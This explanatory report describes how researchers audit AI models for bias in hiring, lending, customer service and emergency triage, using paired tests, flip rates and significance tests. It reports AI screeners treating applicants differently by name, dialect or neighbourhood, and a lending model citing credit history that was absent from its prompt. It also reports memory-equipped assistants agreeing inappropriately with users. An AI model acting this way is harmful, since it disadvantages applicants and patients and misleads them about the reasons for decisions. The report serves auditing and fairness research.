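Here v is the model's internal state, u is the direction for race or gender, v · u is the state's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If texts about white people averaged 4 on the race direction and texts about Black people averaged 2, the edit would set every file's position to 3. The edit leaves the rest of the state unchanged, so in principle the model can still use the applicant's experience and skills.

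In the four open models tested, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5 in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The loss in general ability varied between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-3 12B, a small Google model, lost 3.7.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With company details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the removal of bias, but the rise for Gemma-3 12B looks too large for that, and the edit probably made the model more lenient in general. A company that used this method would have to reset its cut-off and repeat the audit. It would also need access to the model's internals, which an employer renting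 a commercial model does not normally have. The experiment covered only two races and two genders, and did not test whether the edit would reduce a disability penalty.

### Retrieved documents

Many companies connect their assistant to a collection of documents to reduce factual errors. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the collection for each request and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. A résumé screener might retrieve the company's hiring policy or notes on people who did well in the same job. Retrieval can make a summary more accurate, but its effect on bias depends on what the documents contain.

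*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested several models in English, Japanese and Chinese, controlling the amount of stereotyped content in the documents available for retrieval. The stereotypes were often stronger in the models' answers than in the documents, even when the model showed little bias without retrieval.

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found the opposite with ordinary text. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, passages from Wikipedia or from a general collection of web pages, and measured how strongly it preferred stereotypical words to alternatives. In one test sentence, the model had to choose whether Julius rescued "men" or "women" in distress. The overall bias score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3 with either collection. Scores fell for nine of the ten kinds of bias,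 including race, gender, age and disability, and rose only for socio-economic status.

The two results are compatible, because varied general text may dilute a model's stereotypes, while a collection full of stereotypes adds more. A company's own files could resemble either. For example, notes on past hires may describe successful electricians almost entirely as men, and a search for what a good candidate looks like would give the model those notes. Removing biased content from the collection may not be enough. Parihar and Cheng cite an earlier study in which retrieval made outputs less fair even after the researchers had carefully removed such content.

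Combining retrieval with step-by-step reasoning raised the bias score to about 3.4 or 3.5, higher than with neither, although reasoning alone had hardly changed it. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, a little reasoning removed a hiring gap, so an employer cannot assume that reasoning always increases bias or always reduces it. Parihar and Cheng ran each test only once and measured word choices, which may not predict decisions about applicants.

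*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) varied the models, search methods and document collections, and found that retrieval created fairness problems particularly for small models. There is less evidence on how retrieval affects actual decisions. The first version of *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests covering hiring, lending and medical triage, left out retrieval to avoid confusing its effects with those of other features. For now, the practical test is for a company to run the same cases with and without retrieval from its own documents.

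### Remembered details

Some assistants also keep notes on their users and read those notes in later sessions. If a recruiter complains to the screener in March that an older colleague was slow with new software, the remark may still be in its memory when it scores applicants in June.

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated how bias builds up in a model's memory. They gave six models 100 ordinary questions in sequence, rewriting up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced aside, such as a user blaming a setback on some group. After every 20 questions, they asked the model to score people with identical qualifications but different traits. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so a model that gave every group the same average would get zero.

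GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed fairly stable. The larger open models drifted more, and in one set-up the spread between groups in DeepSeek-V3.1 grew by 5.65 points. Prejudiced remarks about one trait also increased bias on another in about 70% of combinations. Remarks that poor people were unreliable, for instance, often led to lower scores for racial minorities. Remarks about older workers were an exception, as they made the models harsher towards older people but often reduced other biases.

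A standing instruction to stay neutral did little, reducing the growth in DeepSeek's spread only from 2.31 to 2.21 points with one memory system. Having a separate model check the remembered remarks and label any that looked biased worked better, cutting the growth to 1.05 points. The checking model had to be capable enough, and a small Llama model in the same role helped little or made things worse. The simulation is closer to a stress test than to a forecast, because few recruiters would make a prejudiced remark in 30% of their messages.

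Even neutral facts about a user can affect unrelated tasks. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models with stored user profiles standard tests of emotional understanding. The questions were about other people in hypothetical situations and had answers that experts agreed on, so the user's identity should have made no difference, but the models did better when the profile described someone privileged. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) shows how such details can reach a decision, though it did not compare groups. Turning memory on raised the rate at which assistants inappropriately agreed with the user from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. Stored details also changed the settings that agents chose when they called other software. An auditor who tests a screener from a new account would miss these effects because the account's memory is empty.

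### Proxies in the application

Removing names and stated traits from an application still leaves proxies, which are details that correlate with a protected characteristic. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, have mostly white students. When the prompt included company details, the models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or a field of study, so this alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. But an edit to the models' internals, which the researchers derived from text that didn't mention these colleges, greatly reduced the gap.

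Dialect is harder to remove because it is present in everything a person writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, many of them in pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When asked to sentence hypothetical murderers, they chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

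The newest model in that study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these rates are out of date, but the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is still useful. GPT-3.5 had been trained on human feedback, a form of post-training, and it described African Americans much more favourably when a prompt named them. Its associations with their dialect were no better. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the prejudice comes from web text and survives because developers train models to avoid open racism but not prejudice against dialect. They did not test that explanation by changing the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises later work that adds some support. Filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training text, and the models that grade answers during post-training often give it lower scores.

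More recent models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated African American English lower on the positive traits, and the gaps grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, by about 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. A screener that ranks applicants against each other could therefore show more dialect bias than one that scores each applicant separately, even if both use the same model.

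Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often widened the gap in side-by-side comparisons, which conflicts with the earlier finding that models treat open references to race more favourably. They then trained one model to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others. The results for side-by-side ratings were also mixed.

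Dialect can also change whether an assistant answers. Haq and Saldías asked two small open models to complete sentences on race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the request used African American English and did not mention race, refusals fell almost to zero, though the answers contained more negative material. The dialect condition relied on a single stock sentence that the researchers wrote with an AI system's help, so it may not represent how people write. Still, a company that tests its customer-service assistant by adding "I'm a Black man" to each message could get very different results from customers who write in their own dialect.

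## Paired tests of hiring decisions

A paired test can detect unequal treatment that arises anywhere in a system, because the auditor needs only the inputs and outputs. The fourteen-model study by Gao and colleagues is a good example to follow step by step because it has a very large sample and a simple yes-or-no answer.

### Building the test

Gao and colleagues started with 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, chosen to match the mix of large companies in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. For each advertisement they invented four candidates, each with an education, a work history, an age and a sex. They made two copies of each candidate, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, which gave 24,024 pairs. They took the names from lists used in the earlier experiments on human employers.

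The researchers showed each model one profile at a time, so it never compared the two copies directly. They used the same prompt to instruct every model to act as a hiring manager, decide whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen, and answer only "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero.

The prompt included the company's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement, but no description of the duties. A "yes" therefore means roughly that the candidate looked plausible for a job with that title, which is a looser judgement than most employers would want from a screener.

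### Counting the pairs that disagree

Each pair can end in four ways. The model can accept both copies, accept only the white-named one, accept only the Black-named one, or reject both. If a, b, c and d are the numbers of pairs in those four groups, and n is the total, then:

white-named acceptance rate = (a + b) / n

Black-named acceptance rate = (a + c) / n

gap = (b − c) / n

Pairs in which the model accepted both copies add equally to the two rates, so their count, a, cancels out of the gap. Pairs in which it rejected both add to neither rate. Neither kind shows which name the model prefers, but both count in n and so affect the size of the gap.

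GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the study, favoured only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether a split like that could be chance. If the model had no preference between the names, each of the 1,396 disagreeing pairs would be like a coin toss. About 698 would go each way, and the count would typically stray from that by about 19. The actual count of 953 is 255 too high, more than 13 times the typical deviation. The test turns this into a single number:

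χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly less likely to find a preference where none exists. If there were no real preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 186 is very strong evidence of a preference.

Four pairs share each advertisement, so the pairs are not fully independent. To account for this, Gao and colleagues recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time drawing whole advertisements at random from their sample. The resulting 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

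Statistical significance is a poor measure of how much the gap matters to applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of the profiles, so its impact ratio is about 0.98, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule. But it rejected so few people that a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected Black-named candidates roughly a quarter more often than white-named ones. An employer that could interview only a tenth of its applicants would need a far stricter screener, and the gap for such a screener cannot be predicted from this experiment.

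McNemar's test also does not detect differences in answers that favour each group about equally often. GPT-5.4-mini, a model from March 2026, favoured the white name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904. The gap is close to zero, yet the model gave different answers to the two copies in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which a temperature of zero does not always eliminate.

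The effects of a candidate's name can cancel out across many decisions. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the candidate's name, and ran each case twice to measure ordinary variation. The factual sentences stayed largely stable. The wording of the final sentence, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job, varied more between names than between runs, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When the researchers simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, changing the name shifted decisions in both directions without consistently helping any group. A test that measures only the net gap between groups would pass such a system, even though some candidates would have had a different result under another name.

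### The reversal in newer models

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Most leaned the other way, as in these examples from Gao and colleagues' results. The last column is calculated from their counts using McNemar's formula.

| Model | "Yes" only for the white name | "Yes" only for the Black name | Gap in percentage points | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
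| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 2.12, favouring white names | 186 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | 0.61, favouring Black names | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01, favouring Black names | 143 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 1.60, favouring Black names | 104 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant | 0.6 |

If none of the fourteen models had any preference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level would still be about 51%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0036. Before the correction, nine of the newer models showed a statistically significant preference for Black names. After it, seven did, because the gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash (0.37 points) and Grok-4.1-fast (0.40 points) were no longer significant.

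The results for sex followed a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs of male and female names in 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. The smallest of those ten gaps, for Gemma-4-31B, was not statistically significant after correction. The other two models, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

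GPT-oss-120b output "yes" for 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt and the advertisements were the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference, so neither result deserves much weight.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In their account, early models reproduced the preferences in their training text, developers then pushed the models towards favouring minority candidates, and better methods have since moved some of them back towards neutrality. This explanation is plausible, and the comparison of base and instruction-tuned models by Wang, Shen and Thaler supports part of it, but Gao and colleagues did not test it. Their models also differ in size, architecture and training text. For example, the smaller of the two Llama models has the largest racial gap in the study, while the larger one, released four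 months later, has no significant racial gap. Either size or training could be responsible for the difference.

The historical claim is also thinner than fourteen models make it sound, because only one of them dates from before 2024.

### Three results for GPT-3.5

That one model, GPT-3.5, also appears in two other large hiring experiments, with different results each time.

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of the 801 real applications for teaching jobs. They chose names from North Carolina voter records and changed pronouns and titles to match. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. To check that the signals worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the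 intended identity, and the exceptions came mainly from weaker models that gave no usable answer.

Across eight models, all now old, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than white ones. GPT-3.5 was about average in this respect, so it leaned the opposite way from what Gao and colleagues found. The researchers then tried to remove the pattern, testing only GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt by translating it into another language and back, removed the interview transcripts, told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines, and replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time.

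*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version, reports the same slight preference for women and non-white candidates. It offers post-training only as a hypothesis to explain this preference. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the later tests covered 11 models and often found differences of only a few percentage points.

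An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, did not use matched pairs. They collected 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, then assembled about 361,000 fictitious ones by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from the real ones. Each résumé received a random name, so the groups should be almost equally qualified on average. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100, with these results:

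| Group | Average score, compared with white men | Chance of scoring at least 80, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a difference of 0.3 on a 100-point scale is equivalent to about 6 in every 100 Black men scoring five points lower, which puts some of them below the cut-off.

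The table also shows why an auditor should look at race and sex together. A Black name raised women's scores by about 0.16 points and lowered men's by 0.30. Averaged over both sexes, the effect of a Black name was −0.07, not significant at the 5% level. An auditor who reported race and sex separately would have concluded that GPT-3.5 favoured women and had almost no racial bias, and missed the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues' main race results combine men and women, so some of their small gaps could hide a similar pattern.

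In the published version, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and reported differences of roughly 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. The researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men. Newer models have replaced these too, so the results describe earlier models rather than those an employer can buy today.

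GPT-3.5 thus favoured white candidates in one experiment, favoured Black candidates in another, and penalised only Black men in the third. The experiments used different jobs, application materials, names and forms of answer, and possibly different releases of the model. Vohra and Ravikiran point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that comparing studies that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered. In their own preregistered experiment, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a name effect that survived correction, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes. The conflicting results also weaken the claim that the direction of bias reversed between model generations, because GPT-3.5, the only old model in Gao and colleagues' study, leaned the same way as newer models when Gaebler and colleagues tested it on candidates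 for teaching jobs.

### Interviews and salaries

A model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. Every résumé had twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models gave the male versions average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher. GPT-4o-mini had favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' interview test, but it estimated $899 more for men when it acted as a recruiter.

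Keita and colleagues changed descriptive words as well as names, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the name. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", on the theory that people often describe men and women differently. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave 300 résumés the same descriptive words in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

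An employer that uses one assistant both to shortlist candidates and to suggest pay would have to test both outputs, because a preference for women in shortlisting does not make up for lower pay offers to the women who are hired.

### An audit of four current models

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested whether screeners respond to qualifications, as well as whether they ignore names, using four newer open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

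The researchers used an AI model to write a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, including a software engineer, a hospital manager and an orthopaedic surgeon. Each résumé met the job's basic requirements. They then made weaker versions by removing up to three required qualifications and stronger ones by adding up to three preferred qualifications, for a total of 210 résumés. Fifteen experts checked a selection of the changes and agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgements.

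The models' scores from 0 to 100 usually moved in the right direction, but their yes-or-no answers often did not change. When the software engineer's résumé lost three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version every time. If yes-or-no answers can stay the same after the loss of three required qualifications, they can also stay the same when a name lowers the score by several points. In direct comparisons, the order of the résumés affected the choice, and all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second.

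For the name test, Roy and colleagues added Indian first names and surnames to the résumés. Only some of the surnames were associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened software résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But the researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results, and found others in the opposite direction, so these examples are not evidence of a caste penalty.

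A parallel test used 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. The researchers compared every pair of groups, treating men and women separately, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Three models showed no significant differences, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names, so an employer with a cut-off of 80 would typically reject the résumé under the Hispanic men's names and accept it under the South Asian women's names.

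Roy and colleagues summarise their name tests as showing little or no bias in any of the models. That summary is fair for the caste surnames but too reassuring for Nemotron-3-Ultra. They also warn that a lack of significant differences does not prove that a model is neutral, which matters here because all the résumés were synthetic and each job had only one basic résumé.

### What a change of name leaves out

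Of these experiments, only Gaebler and colleagues' used applications that people had submitted for a real job. Invented résumés tend to be tidy and complete, whereas real ones have gaps, odd formats and details that hint at a person's background. Even with real applications, a paired test holds those details constant. Gaebler and colleagues gave every applicant one of three Texas universities so that any difference would come from the signals they had changed. This also removed any penalty a model might attach to a historically Black college. They found that models could still accurately infer applicants' race and sex from files without names or pronouns, which is why they call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact.

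The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, so their results may not carry over to a particular employer. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, adding ordinary details about a company produced gaps that a short prompt had not shown. An employer can check its own system fairly cheaply by running the same kind of test with its own prompt, job descriptions and, with suitable privacy protections, past applications.

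Models sometimes fail to detect the group that a version is meant to signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each version, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time. They recognised the white versions 8% of the time and mostly answered that they could not tell. A small gap between two groups is weak evidence of equal treatment if the model has not detected which group a candidate belongs to.

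Names also reveal little about disability, and they are at best a rough guide to age or religion. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same age, so their test could not detect age discrimination. These omissions are serious because a review of hiring experiments on human employers, cited by Keita and colleagues, found discrimination against disabled and older candidates at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. An auditor can test for discrimination of these kinds by changing something other than the name, such as a graduation date. Keita and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included disability-related awards than when it did not.

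## Paired tests of agents, and of lending, health and customer service

A model can write about every group with equal respect and still act on stereotypes. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a travel assistant that chooses a flight with two stops over a direct one because of a stereotype about what the customer will pay. The assistant never mentions this assumption, and all its messages to the customer could still be polite and accurate.

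Alexander and colleagues looked for such choices by having GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each of several groups and pick one of two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Twenty of these offered a formal and an informal way of doing something, such as reserving a childcare place through an online portal or by text message. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal way 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. The researchers deliberately searched for differences and discarded situations that showed none, so the count of 506 doesn't measure how common such differences are. The model was also playing members of these groups, not making decisions about them.

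### Flip rate and score difference

Many systems return both a score and a decision, and a paired test can find a difference in one but not the other. Auditors therefore use two measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes when only the signal of a protected characteristic changes. The score difference is the average size of the change in score, ignoring its direction:

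flip rate = pairs with different decisions / all pairs

score difference = average of |s(x, a) − s(x, b)|

Suppose two loan assistants each score four applications from 0 to 100, once under name A and once under name B, and the bank approves any application that scores at least 70.

| Application | First assistant, A then B | Second assistant, A then B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 82: approved both times | 90, 90: approved both times |
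| 2 | 80, 72: approved both times | 71, 69: approved, then refused |
| 3 | 60, 52: refused both times | 70, 68: approved, then refused |
| 4 | 50, 42: refused both times | 50, 50: refused both times |
| Flip rate | 0% | 50% |
| Score difference | 8 points | 1 point |

The first assistant scores every application eight points lower under name B, but the name never changes a decision. The penalty would lead to refused loans if the bank raised its cut-off to 75, and it would cost applicants money immediately if the bank used the score to set interest rates. The second assistant gives the two names nearly the same scores, but the small differences fall next to the cut-off and change half the decisions.

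Neither measure shows which group is treated worse. A flip rate of 10% could mean that one in ten applicants is refused because of name B, or that the two names are refused equally often. Random variation also increases both measures, so an auditor has to compare them with the noise floor, the difference that appears when the same input is run again unchanged.

### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues used both measures in AgentFairBench to test whether bias grows when a model does more than answer directly. They wrote fictitious profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency). Each profile appeared under six kinds of name, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). For a job applicant, the model decided whether to advance the person and gave a score from 0 to 100. For a loan, it approved or refused and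 chose one of five interest-rate tiers. For a patient, it decided whether to escalate the case and rated the urgency from 1 to 5.

The prompts differed only in one added instruction. It told the model to decide directly, to reason step by step first, or to imagine an advocate and a sceptical reviewer debating the case, or it allowed the model to ask for one more piece of information. A control version added text as long as the reasoning instruction but didn't ask for reasoning, so that the researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from that of a longer prompt.

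The study covered 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Of the 34 combinations of model, workflow and instruction in the main analysis, four showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The highest-scoring group was only 1.44 to 2.67 points ahead of them, and the effect was less than a third as large as the variation between repeated runs. An earlier draft reported a much larger disparity because of an error in how the researchers compared groups with this variation.

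A small difference in scores can still affect decisions. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. This was the only one of the 34 combinations below the four-fifths threshold, and it came from just 24 profiles. The direction of the differences also varied. When Haiku reasoned first, candidates with Black men's names scored lowest, and the spread was 4.54 points, the widest in the main analysis, although it was not significant after correction.

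More elaborate instructions did not consistently widen the differences. Haiku requested more information on 16.7% of job candidates with Black women's names and 10.0% of those with white men's names, a gap that chance could easily explain. These requests are worth measuring because an applicant who has to send extra documents is worse off than one who doesn't, even if both are approved.

AgentFairBench tests less agentic behavior than its name suggests, because each condition is a single model call and no tools are run. The "debate" takes place within one response, and a model that requests more information receives none and still makes a decision. The results therefore show how instructions affect one decision, but they do not rule out that bias grows when an agent searches files, reads what it finds and acts on it.

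### Agents that use tools or work in groups

Few published discrimination tests have an agent carry out several steps with real tools. *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) does this with an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. In this agent, a language model plans the work and calls other programs, for example to classify the image, outline parts of it or draft a report. The researchers ran the agent with five language models on two sets totalling 4,500 questions and recorded every tool call.

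With four of the models, overall accuracy differed by 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points between patients under 60 and older patients. Chance alone could produce much of a gap that size. The accuracy gap between groups was larger, up to 50 points, on questions where the agent used the tool that outlines parts of the image, though a few unusual cases can produce a gap like that if an agent rarely uses a tool. The order of the steps also differed on one set of questions, where the agent more often went back to the image classifier after displaying the image if the patient was male.

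Xu and colleagues compared different patients, so their study was not a paired test. The men and women may have had different illnesses, or the questions about one group may have been harder, and either could explain why the agent took different steps. An auditor cannot easily turn a man's X-ray into a woman's, but a loan or job application is easier to change. A company could therefore run paired files through a complete copy of its agent and compare the tool calls as well as the decisions.

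Small disparities can also grow when one model passes its output to another or repeatedly revises its own work, according to several studies cited by Nghiem and colleagues. A group of agents may even show a disparity that none of its members shows. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) simulated many such groups working on credit scoring and income estimation, and varied how the agents communicated and collaborated. Some of the groups' decisions were biased in ways that the researchers could not trace to any individual agent.

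Suppose, for example, that two agents review loan applications and the bank lends only if both approve. Each agent approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B, so each looks fair when tested alone. They approve the same 60 people in group A but often disagree about group B, where only 36 people get both approvals. The joint approval rates are 60% and 36%, an impact ratio of 0.6. Real agents may produce bias in other ways, such as by persuading each other, but Madigan and colleagues still recommend testing the agents together.

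### Mortgage applications

Several early experiments on lending stated the applicant's race in the prompt. Bowen and colleagues, for example, built 6,000 test applications from 1,000 real ones, varied race and credit score, and found racial disparities in the underwriting decisions of GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. A real lender is unlikely to tell a model the applicant's race. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), who describe Bowen and colleagues' experiment in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the applicant's neighbourhood instead.

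The researchers started with mortgage applications that lenders in five US states had refused in 2023. Each came from an area with a Black or Hispanic majority, or one where at least 30% of residents were Asian. For each application, they made a second version that changed the applicant's location to a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. They kept the applicant's own income, debts and requested loan the same. This produced 8,373 pairs. Four small open models approved or refused each version and, when refusing, chose from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report to the government.

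The average gaps in the table cover 15 combinations of state and minority group. The last column gives one significant result for each model.

| Model | Average gap in refusals | Refusal rates in one combination, minority area and white area |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 54.7% and 34.0% (Hispanic areas, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 50.4% and 37.3% (Hispanic areas, New York) |
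| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 68.7% and 62.5% (Black areas, New York) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 49.8% and 47.5% (Black areas, Illinois) |

An audit of decisions alone would probably have passed Mistral-7B, but its reasons for refusing applicants differed with the neighborhood they lived in. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the applicant lived in a Hispanic area and 2.56 when the same applicant lived in a white one. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. An applicant who learns that her debts are too high knows what to change and can object if the figure is wrong, but she can't tell what to change or dispute when the reason is "Other". Regulation B, the federal rule on fair lending, requires lenders to give specific reasons.

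Llama-Open-Finance-8B also gave unfounded reasons for some refusals. It cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for applicants from Black areas in Georgia and 45.9% of refusals for those from the matching white areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

Instructions to be fair had unpredictable effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to disregard the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to comply with fair-lending law increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The same instruction increased the number of combinations in which a model cited "Other" significantly more often for minority areas, from 20 to 35 out of 60.

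The gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. The public records that Agarwal and colleagues used do not include credit scores or savings, so the models had little information beyond income, debts and the neighbourhood. The prompt also stated each area's minority percentage, which a careful lender would leave out. The researchers did not use the message format on which each model was trained, which may have weakened the fairness instructions. The experiment also did not include the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use. The gaps are therefore poor estimates for any particular lender, but Mistral-7B's results are a good argument for checking refusal reasons as well as refusal rates.

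### Emergency departments

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on emergency triage. They wrote short case descriptions from a Boston hospital's records, including each patient's symptoms, vital signs and medications, and added a fictitious first name. They made a second version of each case with the patient's sex reversed and a matching name, which gave 9,346 pairs. The models rated each case's urgency on the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use.

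Flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron-3-Super's changes disadvantaged men slightly more often than women, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. That ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash and close to even for the other two models. A hospital that chose a model by flip rate alone could therefore choose one that regularly makes women wait longer.

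Changing a patient's sex often changed DeepSeek-V3.1's rating. Checking the ratings against later hospital admissions would not have exposed this problem, because the two matched about equally well for men and women.

Removing the name, sex and age from each case reduced Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as its noise floor of 0.4%. It also removed the tilt against women in DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings, but part of the tilt came back when the researchers restored the patient's age. This is a problem for hospitals, because age often matters medically. When asked to reason step by step, four of the five models changed their ratings more often, and all five agreed less with the hospital's own triage staff.

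A flip can be medically justified. For example, a young woman's abdominal pain may come from an ectopic pregnancy, which can justify rating her case as more urgent than a man's. Young and Matthews left out obstetric cases and did not pair 22 others that depended on the patient's sex, but some legitimate differences may remain. An earlier experiment by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, using more than 150,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux, found a smaller effect. Identical cases received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female.

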